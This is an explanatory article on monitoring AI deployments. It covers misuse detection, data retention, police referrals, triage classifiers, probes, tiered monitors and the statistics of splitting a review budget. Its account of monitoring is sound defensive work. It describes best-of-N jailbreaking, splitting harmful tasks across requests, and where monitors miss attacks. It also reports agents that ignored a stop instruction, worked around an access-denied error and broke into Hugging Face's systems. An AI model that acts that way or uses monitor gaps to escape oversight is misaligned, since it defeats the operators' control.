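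At an average of five conversations per account, reading one day's traffic from every flagged account would take about 10,150 reviews, which is more than the operator's daily budget. Suppose the operator adds a second test, a content classifier that flags 80% of misusing accounts and 2% of harmless ones, with errors independent of the first score's. Both tests would flag 24 misusers and 40 harmless accounts. More than a third of these flags would be correct, and reading them would take about 320 reviews, but the operator would miss six more misusers. The improvement would be smaller if the errors were not independent, and they are unlikely to be, since the security consultant would set off both tests for the same reason.

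### Requests that matter together

A user can divide a harmful task into requests that would each pass a check. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later one, the user asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. System administrators ask all of these questions, but together the questions could be preparation for a break-in.

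Anthropic describes a real case of this kind involving a group it links to Russian espionage. The group's automated workflows researched and registered web domains, set up hosting, and used it to send phishing emails. Any small business might ask for help registering a domain.

Repetition can also reveal an attack. In best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives as an example, an attacker submits hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt until one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, at least one in 300 will succeed about 78% of the time. The attacker's purpose is fairly obvious to an operator who sees all 300 attempts, but harder to infer from the one odd prompt that succeeded.

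Sampling individual conversations at random breaks up sequences of linked requests. At a sampling rate of 1%, the chance of reading both of two linked conversations is one in 10,000. An operator looking for sequences has to select whole accounts and read their recent history, or have a program examine linked conversations together. An agent's actions within a single long task also need to be examined together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that continues to act after someone tells it to stop. The same action might have been acceptable before the instruction.

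### Whole channels

Operators can also set the level of scrutiny for each channel, such as a consumer app, an API, a contractor platform or internal agents. They might consider who has access, which tools the model can use there, and which safeguards are active. This is the least intrusive of the criteria in this section because the operator doesn't need to profile anyone. It is also hard for an outside attacker to change, since the operator decides what each channel can do.

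The sampling rates that ai.rud.is lists for Anthropic's internal traffic depend partly on the software employees use to run the model. One monitor examines 25% of the tool calls classed as impactful from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows tool use and, inconsistently, 0.02% of the remainder. An employee who does the same work with a home-made program instead of a common coding agent could therefore unintentionally make examination 125 times less likely.

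If an operator misjudges a surface, the mistake affects everything that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later acknowledged that an earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

### The dispute over stored history

An operator needs stored records to build baselines and link requests. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable 5. The rule applied on every platform, but it affected only organisations that had arranged for zero data retention. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans.

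Anthropic explains the rule by saying that some attacks, including best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, become visible only across many requests. In a risk report that Axios quotes, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but still called storage "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". ai.rud.is considers another reason better grounded, namely that someone with a stolen key may attack the customer it belongs to. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests.

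There is good evidence that these campaigns exist, but it doesn't establish how long operators should store data. Except for one distillation case, the cases in Anthropic's threat report all involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which the 30-day retention rule doesn't cover. The company's pages on the rule don't explain why it chose 30 days over 10 or 90. The three weeks of activity with the stolen key would fit within 30 days, but a campaign that paused for two months would not.

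Many customers objected that they could not let a supplier keep their data. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing their data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Anthropic also heard that a company that adds a supplier with access to sensitive data may have to notify its own customers and change their contracts. Some firms must also follow rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and those rules would exclude an outside reviewer.

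OpenAI responded to the same problem in August with a preview of Private Safety Processing. Its existing systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately, while the new one looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays in the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's storage encrypted with keys the customer controls. According to OpenAI, its staff receive only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also keeps logs under the customer's control.

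These designs separate the analysis of data from access to it, which answers much of the objection, but they also make the provider less able to check a flag. A customer's security team can recognise an engineer's odd project, but it may be slow to report its own company's misconduct. An attacker who divides a task among accounts at several companies would also be harder to detect, unless the automated system can compare logs across companies.

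Willing's headline overstates how far Anthropic retreated. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models designated as recently as 9 November 2026, still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications while they wait for the new system. Real-time classifiers still check that traffic, but by Anthropic's own reasoning they will miss attacks that are visible only across multiple requests.

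### The burden on unusual users

Reviewing an account is more intrusive than reviewing a request. A reviewer who opens a month of someone's conversations to investigate a burst of activity may also learn about their divorce. Storing the history is also risky, even if no reviewer opens it, because attackers may steal it or a court may order the operator to hand it over.

Monitors will also flag some people more often than others. Security researchers ask about intrusions, toxicologists ask about poisons, and novelists may ask about either. Night-shift workers use their accounts at hours when a thief in another time zone might. The size of the disparity is unknown because operators haven't published flag rates for such groups, but small differences in a monitor's accuracy can produce large differences in how often it flags each account.

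Suppose an operator reviews any account with at least three flagged messages, and a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in English and 5% in another language. If the errors are independent, an English speaker who sends 100 harmless messages has about an 8% chance of review, while a speaker of the other language has about an 88% chance. An operator who adds up flags should therefore check the false alarm rate in each language first.

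Operators could reduce the disparity by comparing people with their peers, so that a penetration tester's account counts as unusual only if it differs from those of other penetration testers. But this might require collecting more personal information, because operators would need to learn each user's occupation, either by asking for proof or by inferring it from conversations.

Operators can also ban people by mistake. Anthropic reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, or about one appeal for every 20 bans. Many banned users may have switched to another chatbot instead of appealing, so the low number of appeals isn't evidence that the other bans were correct. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If 1% of those bans were mistaken, that would be 114,000 accounts.

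### Conversations that reached the police

Anthropic reported several users to the police in 2026. These cases appear to have started with threatening words rather than an unusual pattern of use, but they show that a reviewer opening a conversation can lead to a police report.

In August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned the account and contacted San Francisco police four days after the messages. The man said he had been joking. By early September, police had not arrested or charged him.

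On 26 September, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. The second message would mean little without the first. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest report, according to which Anthropic's automated monitoring picked up the statements and a human review team reported them. Deputies arrested the woman, and prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony. She said she used AI like a diary, and *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that she was apparently unaware that employees could read what she wrote.

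In South Korea, a man frustrated with Claude's answers threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic passed his message and details to the FBI, which contacted Korean police. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that officers searched his home while a tactical unit stood by, found nothing hazardous and closed the case. According to 김 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, the man sent the message on 24 November and the police arrived on 2 December. That eight-day delay would have been too long if the threat had been real.

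The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records that the San Francisco Standard had obtained. Anthropic filed at least nine reports during the year about threats to its staff or offices, and five of these concerned conversations with Claude or customer support. The company gave police identifying information in all five, even when its security staff doubted the threat. An analyst who reported a bomb threat in July told police he didn't find it credible. In another case, a man in Oklahoma who had threatened to bring a pistol to the office over a refund later said that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do".

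Critics object to both the surveillance and the secrecy of the rules. Common Dreams calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime", citing a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist who would try to predict incidents. Brinsa accepts that the company had reason to act in the August and Florida cases, but points out that it publishes no threshold for contacting police and doesn't say who decides or how quickly. When Anthropic is the possible victim, it also judges how serious the threat is.

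An Anthropic spokesperson said of the August case, "This is our safeguards process working as intended." Anthropic also points to its limits on access to business customers' stored conversations. By default no employee can read them, only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records every access. OpenAI argues that human review protects users because automated systems may miss "intent or nuance". It also lets people appeal enforcement decisions.

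The strongest argument for reporting users to the police comes from a case in which OpenAI didn't. Its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Mother Jones (2026) reports. The user had also opened a second account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police, according to DW. OpenAI now says it would refer such an account to the police, The Logic reports. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* adds that OpenAI will report threats even if the user names no target or time.

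A lower threshold will catch more people who are planning violence, and also more who are joking or venting. How many of each is unknown, partly because companies don't publish the figures. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic's report on government requests leaves out the referrals the company makes on its own initiative (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement*, 2026).

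## How the triage classifier assigns traffic

Most triage classifiers reduce what the operator knows about a request, such as its topic, its length and the account's history, to a single score and compare it with a threshold.

Suppose the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" reaches the invented deployment. A program first extracts features, which are the facts that the classifier can use. The question mentions a medicine, it is nine words long and in English, and the account has behaved normally. Logistic regression, one of the simplest trained classifiers, has a starting value and a weight for each feature, and adds up those that apply. If the starting value is −7.5 and mentioning a medicine adds 3.5, the total, z, is −4. The score is

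1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which comes to about 0.018, or an estimated 1.8% chance that the conversation contains a failure. A request for a sonnet has none of the weighted features, so its total stays at −7.5 and its score is about 0.055%. With a threshold of 0.3%, the question about ibuprofen enters the edge stratum and the sonnet enters the routine stratum.

The stratum determines which monitors run. For example, a language model acting as judge might read every edge conversation and pass the worrying ones to people, while only a small random sample of the routine stratum is checked. A conversation can also change stratum, because the program can score the whole conversation again if the user adds a message such as "I've already had twelve today".

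An offline classifier can use the model's answer as well as the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how much this helps Anthropic's real-time weapons classifiers. The older system judged prompts and answers separately. When a new classifier judged each answer together with its prompt, people hired to defeat the safeguards found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. The new classifier cost 50% more to run.

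Some classifiers use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, instead of features an engineer chose. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score with the formula above. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

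Their training data labelled whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. They trained the probe mainly on the tokens it scored highest, so that it wouldn't learn to treat innocent openings as harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time to keep one odd word from triggering it. An operator who rents a model through another company's API usually can't use a probe, because the API doesn't expose the activations.

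### Rules, trained classifiers and prompted models

Hand-written rules take very little compute to run, and anyone can read a rule to see why it fired. A rule that sends every conversation containing a drug name to the edge stratum would catch the ibuprofen question. But it would miss "Can I take my painkillers with my blood pressure tablets?" and wrongly include a crossword clue about aspirin. Engineers can add more rules to fix these errors, but a list of several hundred rules is hard to understand.

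Trained classifiers can recognise wordings that nobody listed. They take little compute to run, but the operator has to collect labelled examples, and the scores from a classifier with millions of weights are hard to explain. Retraining a classifier can fix some errors and cause others. When Anthropic retrained one on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks in a test fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

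A prompted language model needs no training. The operator describes in words what belongs in the edge stratum and can change the description in minutes. The model can also give a reason for its classification, though that reason may not be the true one. The drawback is cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a model as capable as the one being monitored to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

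Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared probes with prompted models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These are some of their error rates:

| Classifier | Unrelated harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
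| Improved probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |

The improved probe did nearly as well as the language model overall, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The simple probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts because it averages its scores over the whole input, and a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. The improved probe instead uses the highest-scoring run of ten tokens. Training a different probe on long prompts also worked, but training then cost 22 times as much.

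In the invented deployment, a rate of 0.3% in the first column would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.7% would mean about 7,000.

Operators can combine these methods. Rules work well for facts the system already records, such as an error message or the surface a request came through, but judging whether a question about network security is innocent requires a model.

### Thresholds and calibration

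A lower threshold puts more failures and many more harmless conversations into the edge stratum. The table shows how this might work in the invented deployment. Recall here is the share of all 1,000 failures that enter the edge stratum.

| Threshold | Conversations in the edge stratum | Failures in it | Recall | One failure in every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10,000 | 300 | 30% | 33 |
| 0.3% | 50,000 | 600 | 60% | 83 |
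| 0.08% | 200,000 | 800 | 80% | 250 |
| 0.025% | 500,000 | 930 | 93% | 538 |

Each further increase in recall requires more extra conversations per additional failure caught. Lowering the threshold from 0.3% to 0.08% catches one more failure for every 750 extra conversations. Lowering it again to 0.025% catches one more for every 2,300.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but can reduce the number of failures that people find. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly drawn conversations a day from the edge stratum will find 300 failures at the highest threshold, 120 at 0.3%, and 40 at 0.08%. A low threshold makes more sense if an automated monitor can read the whole stratum.

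AI companies have chosen thresholds in several ways. For a classifier that recognises biology, OpenAI required recall of at least 95% and accepted the resulting false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues instead chose a threshold at which their classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the classifier that judges prompts and answers together refused only 0.038%, so a threshold chosen on one set of conversations may give a quite different refusal rate on another. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on unrelated prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The weight of 50 reflects how rare attacks are.

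A threshold of 0.3% has a clear meaning only if the scores are calibrated, which means they match observed failure rates. For example, about 2% of the conversations that score about 2% should contain a failure. A classifier can rank conversations well without being calibrated. If it doubled every score, the ranking would stay the same, and an operator who always reviewed the top 5% would still review the same conversations.

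The doubling would matter to an operator who treats scores as probabilities. A review is worth its cost if the chance of finding a failure, multiplied by the value of finding one, exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs $2 and finding a failure is worth $400, the threshold is 2/400, or 0.5%. With doubled scores, the operator would also review conversations whose true chance of failure was 0.25%, spending $800 for each failure found among them.

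To check calibration, reviewers can read a random sample of conversations with similar scores. If they read 1,000 that score about 2% and find eight failures instead of about 20, those scores are roughly two and a half times too high. The operator can correct them without retraining the classifier by fitting a curve that converts raw scores into observed failure rates. Scores as low as 0.04%, which most conversations in the routine stratum have, are much harder to check. A sample of 10,000 such conversations should contain four failures if the scores are accurate, but it could easily contain four even if the true failure rate were half as high.

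Scores that are right on average may still be too low in Nyanja and too high in English. They also go out of date. If a new model fails half as often, the old scores will be twice as high as they should be.

### Cheap screens and costly monitors

In tiered monitoring, an inexpensive triage classifier screens all the traffic and passes a fraction of it, called the edge stratum, to a more expensive monitor. The edge stratum is small enough for the monitor to read in full.

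If the screen uses *a* units of compute per conversation, the monitor uses *b*, and the screen passes on a fraction *f* of the traffic, the average compute per conversation is *a* + *f* × *b*. Cunningham and colleagues first built a system whose screen used about a third as much compute as its monitor and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The system therefore used about 0.33*b* + 0.10*b* = 0.43*b* per conversation, less than half the compute needed to run the monitor on everything. The screen accounted for 77% of that, so a more efficient monitor would have reduced the total only slightly. They replaced the screen with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, reducing the average to about 0.055*b*, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

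The table compares four versions of Anthropic's system. A "serious weakness" means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the test's eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Relative cost | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
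| Small classifier as screen, larger one as monitor | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe as screen, larger classifier as monitor | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final version uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. Most of the saving comes from tiering, but updates to the larger classifier and the software around it had already cut that classifier's compute to a third. The 0.05% refusal rate, measured on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, includes correct refusals, so the rate of false alarms must be lower. At that refusal rate, the classifier would refuse 500 conversations a day in the invented deployment.

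Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the most robust of the four. The savings are well established, but the evidence for greater robustness is limited because it rests on one weakness found in 198,000 attempts. At the single classifier's rate, testers would have expected to find about 1.75 weaknesses, so chance could easily explain finding only one.

Tiering lowers recall because the system catches a failure only if both classifiers flag it. Suppose the screen forwards 90% of failures and the monitor detects 80% of those it receives. If their errors are independent, the system catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of failures. Of 1,000 failures, the screen misses 100 and the monitor misses another 180. A perfect monitor would raise the total only to 90%, because it never receives the 100 that the screen missed. The triage classifier in the invented deployment has a recall of 60%, so a monitor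 confined to the edge stratum can catch at most 60% of all failures.

False alarms multiply too, as with the two tests for misused accounts. Suppose the screen wrongly passes on 5% of harmless conversations and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of those it reads, again with independent errors:

| Arrangement | Failures caught | False alarms a day | Conversations the costly monitor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
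| Monitor reads everything, no screen | 800 | about 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Screen first, then monitor | 720 | about 1,000 | about 51,000 |
| Both read everything, and either can raise an alarm | 980 | about 69,000 | 1,000,000 |

Adding the screen removes 95% of the false alarms but misses a tenth of the failures that the monitor alone would catch. An operator whose alarms go to a few human reviewers would probably accept this, but one looking for catastrophic failures might not.

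Real errors are seldom independent. The recall of the sequence could be as high as 80% if the screen and the monitor tend to miss the same failures, or as low as 70% if they miss entirely different ones. Similar mistakes therefore do less harm in a strict sequence, but different mistakes help when the operator combines two assessments of the same conversation.

In Anthropic's final system, the probe passes some exchanges to a larger classifier, and the final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less on how to rank attacks than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why averaging the probe's and classifier's scores improved detection. But averaging can't catch an attack that the probe scored too low to pass on.

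The system built by Kramár and colleagues uses the probe's classification when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the prompts in between to a language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. They also report a combination that beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash than the best setting made the results worse, because Flash's classification then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was usually right. The margins of error were wide, so the savings are more certain than the improvement in accuracy. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

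OpenAI's biology monitor, introduced with ChatGPT agent in 2025, first uses a fast classifier to decide whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides whether the answer falls into a prohibited category, such as help with making a weapon. The monitor covers all of the product's traffic and checks users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%, so about a quarter of what it passed on had nothing to do with biology. The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. The product of the two recalls, about 80%, is a poor estimate of what the system catches. The topic classifier's recall covers all biology, including homework about photosynthesis, and may be higher or lower on dangerous requests. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult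 cases, including some that an earlier version had missed. The system also checks each turn at several points, so it has several chances to catch a harmful exchange. OpenAI published no cost figures.

When OpenAI extended the monitor to its GPT-5 reasoning models, it repeated these results without retesting the monitor on the new traffic. The topic classifier's precision probably changed, because precision depends on how much of the traffic is about biology. OpenAI did check the monitor against 60 examples of jailbreaks that outside testers had found for GPT-5. The monitor would have blocked 58, and OpenAI judged that the other two weren't harmful. This is encouraging, although the examples came from only six groups of similar attacks.

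### The case for examining everything

If a strong monitor read all the traffic, the operator wouldn't need a triage classifier and couldn't miss failures by putting them in the wrong stratum. OpenAI does almost this with the coding agents its employees use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the company reported in March 2026 that its monitoring covered more than 99.9% of this traffic. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use, and sends suspicious sessions to people.

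Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before choosing a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less common but didn't stop.

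These numbers are a good argument for full coverage. Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, at most one run in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. A random 1% sample would have contained about ten of the 1,000 alerts. The monitor also flagged every problem employees had reported on their own, and others they hadn't. Full coverage by a program can also be less intrusive than it sounds, because people see only the sessions it flags.

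Another argument comes from a later incident, in July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, made after the event.

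Coverage figures also depend on which traffic the operator counts. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe an outside check of how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity its monitoring covered as of 21 July. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, gives the resulting estimates: monitoring could reach 99.2% of the internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic that came from strong models through an API, and the true share could lie outside that range. The small remainder in the March figure wasn't a random sample, because it came mainly from custom and local set-ups, which may well have unusual problems.

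The main reply to the argument for full coverage is that a monitor can misjudge a conversation it reads. A monitor with 80% recall that reads everything misses 200 of the invented deployment's 1,000 daily failures. Running it again would recover few of them if it misses the same kinds each time. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how many problems its monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor caught everything that employees reported, although this is a weak test because people report what they notice, and noticeable problems are probably easier for a monitor to catch. It also got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several respects.

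A monitor built on the same model as the agents it checks might share their mistakes. If both classify a shortcut as acceptable, the monitor won't flag it. A monitor that reads written reasoning also depends on that reasoning staying informative. OpenAI tries not to grade its models' reasoning during training, because grading could teach them to write what graders reward. But it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear drop in how informative the reasoning was to monitors, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

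Cost is a further obstacle to monitoring customer traffic, because customers send far more of it than employees do. Even for internal traffic, OpenAI now uses several layers of monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. The company also audits current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

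Audits are necessary with full coverage too, and they take a lot of reading. If the monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate read all of the invented deployment's traffic, the 200 failures it missed would be among about 979,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who used the whole day's budget to read a random 10,000 of those conversations would find about two of the failures.

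## Dividing the review budget between strata

Once the triage classifier has sorted a day's traffic, the operator has to decide how many reviews to assign to each stratum. In the invented deployment, the operator must divide 10,000 reviews between 50,000 edge conversations and 950,000 routine ones.

### Combining samples taken at different rates

An operator who reviews the strata at different rates can't simply pool the results. Suppose reviewers find 26 failures in 2,180 edge conversations and three in 7,820 routine ones. Pooling gives 29 failures in 10,000 conversations, or 0.29%. That is almost three times the true rate of 0.1%, because the reviewers read a much larger share of the edge stratum. The stratified estimator instead weights each stratum's failure rate by the stratum's share of the traffic and adds up the results:

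estimated failure rate = Σ Wₕ pₕ

Here Wₕ is the share of all traffic in stratum h, and pₕ is the failure rate among the conversations reviewed there. In the example, 0.05 × 1.193% + 0.95 × 0.038% comes to 0.096%, or about 960 failures a day. Each failure that reviewers find represents about 23 failures in the edge stratum and about 121 in the routine stratum. If reviewers had found four routine failures instead of three, the daily estimate would have been about 121 higher.

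The variance of the estimate measures how much it changes from one random sample to another:

variance = Σ Wₕ² Sₕ² / nₕ × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ)

Stratum h contains Nₕ conversations, and reviewers read nₕ of them. Sₕ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the stratum. When the outcome is pass or fail, Sₕ is about √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's true failure rate. This gives 0.109 for the edge stratum and 0.0205 for the routine one. The last factor falls to zero when reviewers read the whole stratum. It is close to 1 in most of these examples, so the figures below omit it.

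### The most precise estimate

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the split that minimises this variance for a total of n reviews:

nₕ = n × Wₕ Sₕ / Σ Wⱼ Sⱼ

Neyman allocation gives each stratum reviews in proportion to Wₕ Sₕ, its share of conversations times the standard deviation of its outcomes. This product is 0.05 × 0.109, or about 0.0054, for the edge stratum and 0.95 × 0.0205, or about 0.0195, for the routine stratum. The edge stratum therefore gets about 2,180 reviews and the routine stratum 7,820. A conversation in the edge stratum is about five times as likely to be read as a routine one, although it is 28 times as likely to contain a failure. The difference in review rates is smaller because, for rare failures, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the failure rate.

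The table compares this split with others. The estimate falls within two standard errors of the truth on about 19 days in 20.

| Edge reviews | Routine reviews | Failures found a day | Standard error, in failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (proportional to size) | 9,500 | 10 | 315 |
| 2,180 (Neyman) | 7,820 | 30 | 250 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 62 | 285 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 97 | 440 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 120 | No estimate possible |

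Neyman allocation gives an estimate with about 38% less variance than simple random sampling, which would need about 16,000 reviews to match it. Proportional allocation reduces the variance by less than 1%. With failures this rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from which conversations reviewers draw within each stratum, and proportional allocation only fixes how many they draw from each.

If reviews take longer in one stratum than in another, the operator divides each stratum's Wₕ Sₕ by the square root of its time per review. Suppose an edge conversation takes 12 minutes to review and a routine one takes three. A budget of 30,000 minutes would cover about 900 edge reviews and 6,400 routine ones. The edge stratum's share of the reviews falls from 22% to 12%, but it takes up 36% of the reviewers' time.

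### The most failures caught

An operator who only wants to catch failures should review only cases from the edge stratum, but that is the one split in the table that makes it impossible to estimate the failure rate. A compromise can serve both aims fairly well. An even split finds six times as many failures as random sampling and gives a slightly more precise estimate.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) reports a similar conflict in models that classify code. It compares 13 ways of choosing 200 cases to check. In detecting duplicated code, a method that strongly favoured risky cases found 97 failures, while random selection found 41. But its estimates of the models' accuracy were typically wrong by about 9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for random selection. A method that spread its checks across the whole range of risk scores was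 wrong by about 2 points but found only 40 failures. In another task, an adaptive method found 58% more failures than random selection, with an error of 4.0 points instead of 3.4. These models fail much more often than a deployed chatbot should, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to chatbots.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do, so an operator can weight each kind of failure by severity and rank strata by failure rate multiplied by average severity. The routine stratum would then rank first only if its failures were, on average, more than 28 times as severe as those in the edge stratum. But following this ranking would still send every review to the top stratum, so the operator also needs a minimum sampling rate for each stratum.

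Suppose the edge stratum consists of 10,000 conversations about self-harm, with a failure rate of 0.6%, and 40,000 others, with a failure rate of 1.35%. The operator considers a failure in the first group ten times as bad as one in the second. It reviews at least 0.5% of the routine stratum, which takes 4,750 reviews, and at least 2.5% of the 40,000 other edge conversations, which takes 1,000. The remaining 4,250 reviews go to the self-harm conversations. Reviewers then find about 41 failures a day, of which 25 concern self-harm. If the operator had spread the same 5,250 edge reviews evenly across the edge stratum, reviewers would have found 65 failures a day, but only six about self-harm.

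Severity weights can also change the allocation for estimation when the operator wants to know the total harm rather than the number of failures. Suppose ten of the 400 daily failures in the routine stratum are 100 times as severe as all the others. The standard deviation of harm in that stratum is then so large that Neyman allocation gives it about 9,830 of the 10,000 reviews. Even then, reviewers would find a severe failure only about once every ten days. Severity weights can direct the reviews sensibly, but they can't make up for a budget too small to find such rare events.

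Some operators review conversations to decide whether to release an updated model. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) treats this as a series of bets, which grow more profitable as evidence accumulates. Neyman allocation can give a low chance of review to the prompts that most limit the size of the bets. Operators deciding whether to release a model may therefore need to divide their review budget differently from those who want a precise failure rate.

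### Allocating without knowing the failure rates

Neyman's formula depends on Sₕ, which an operator can't calculate without knowing the failure rates it is trying to estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider the method generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating the variance in each stratum would itself take many expert labels. They assume the operator sends out a single batch for labelling and can't adjust the allocation as results arrive.

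Alternatively, the operator can run a pilot. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, describes taking a few samples from each stratum, estimating the standard deviations, and allocating the remaining budget by Neyman's formula. This works badly when failures are rare. If the operator in the invented deployment read 1,000 routine conversations as a pilot, it would find no failures about two times in three. The estimated standard deviation for that stratum would then be zero, and the formula would assign every remaining review to the edge stratum. *TS-Neyman* (2026) tries to avoid such mistakes by continuing to sample strata whose variances are still uncertain. It also notes that an operator wastes part of its budget if it keeps exploring strata with little variation.

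Smaller errors matter much less. If the operator overestimated the routine stratum's standard deviation by 50%, it would make about 1,570 edge reviews instead of 2,180, and the variance would be only 3% above the minimum. Underestimating the standard deviation by half would raise the variance by about 9%. With daily monitoring, thirty days of proportional sampling would find about 120 routine failures, enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 10% if the failure rate hadn't changed. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's objection is therefore convincing for a single batch but weaker for continuous monitoring.

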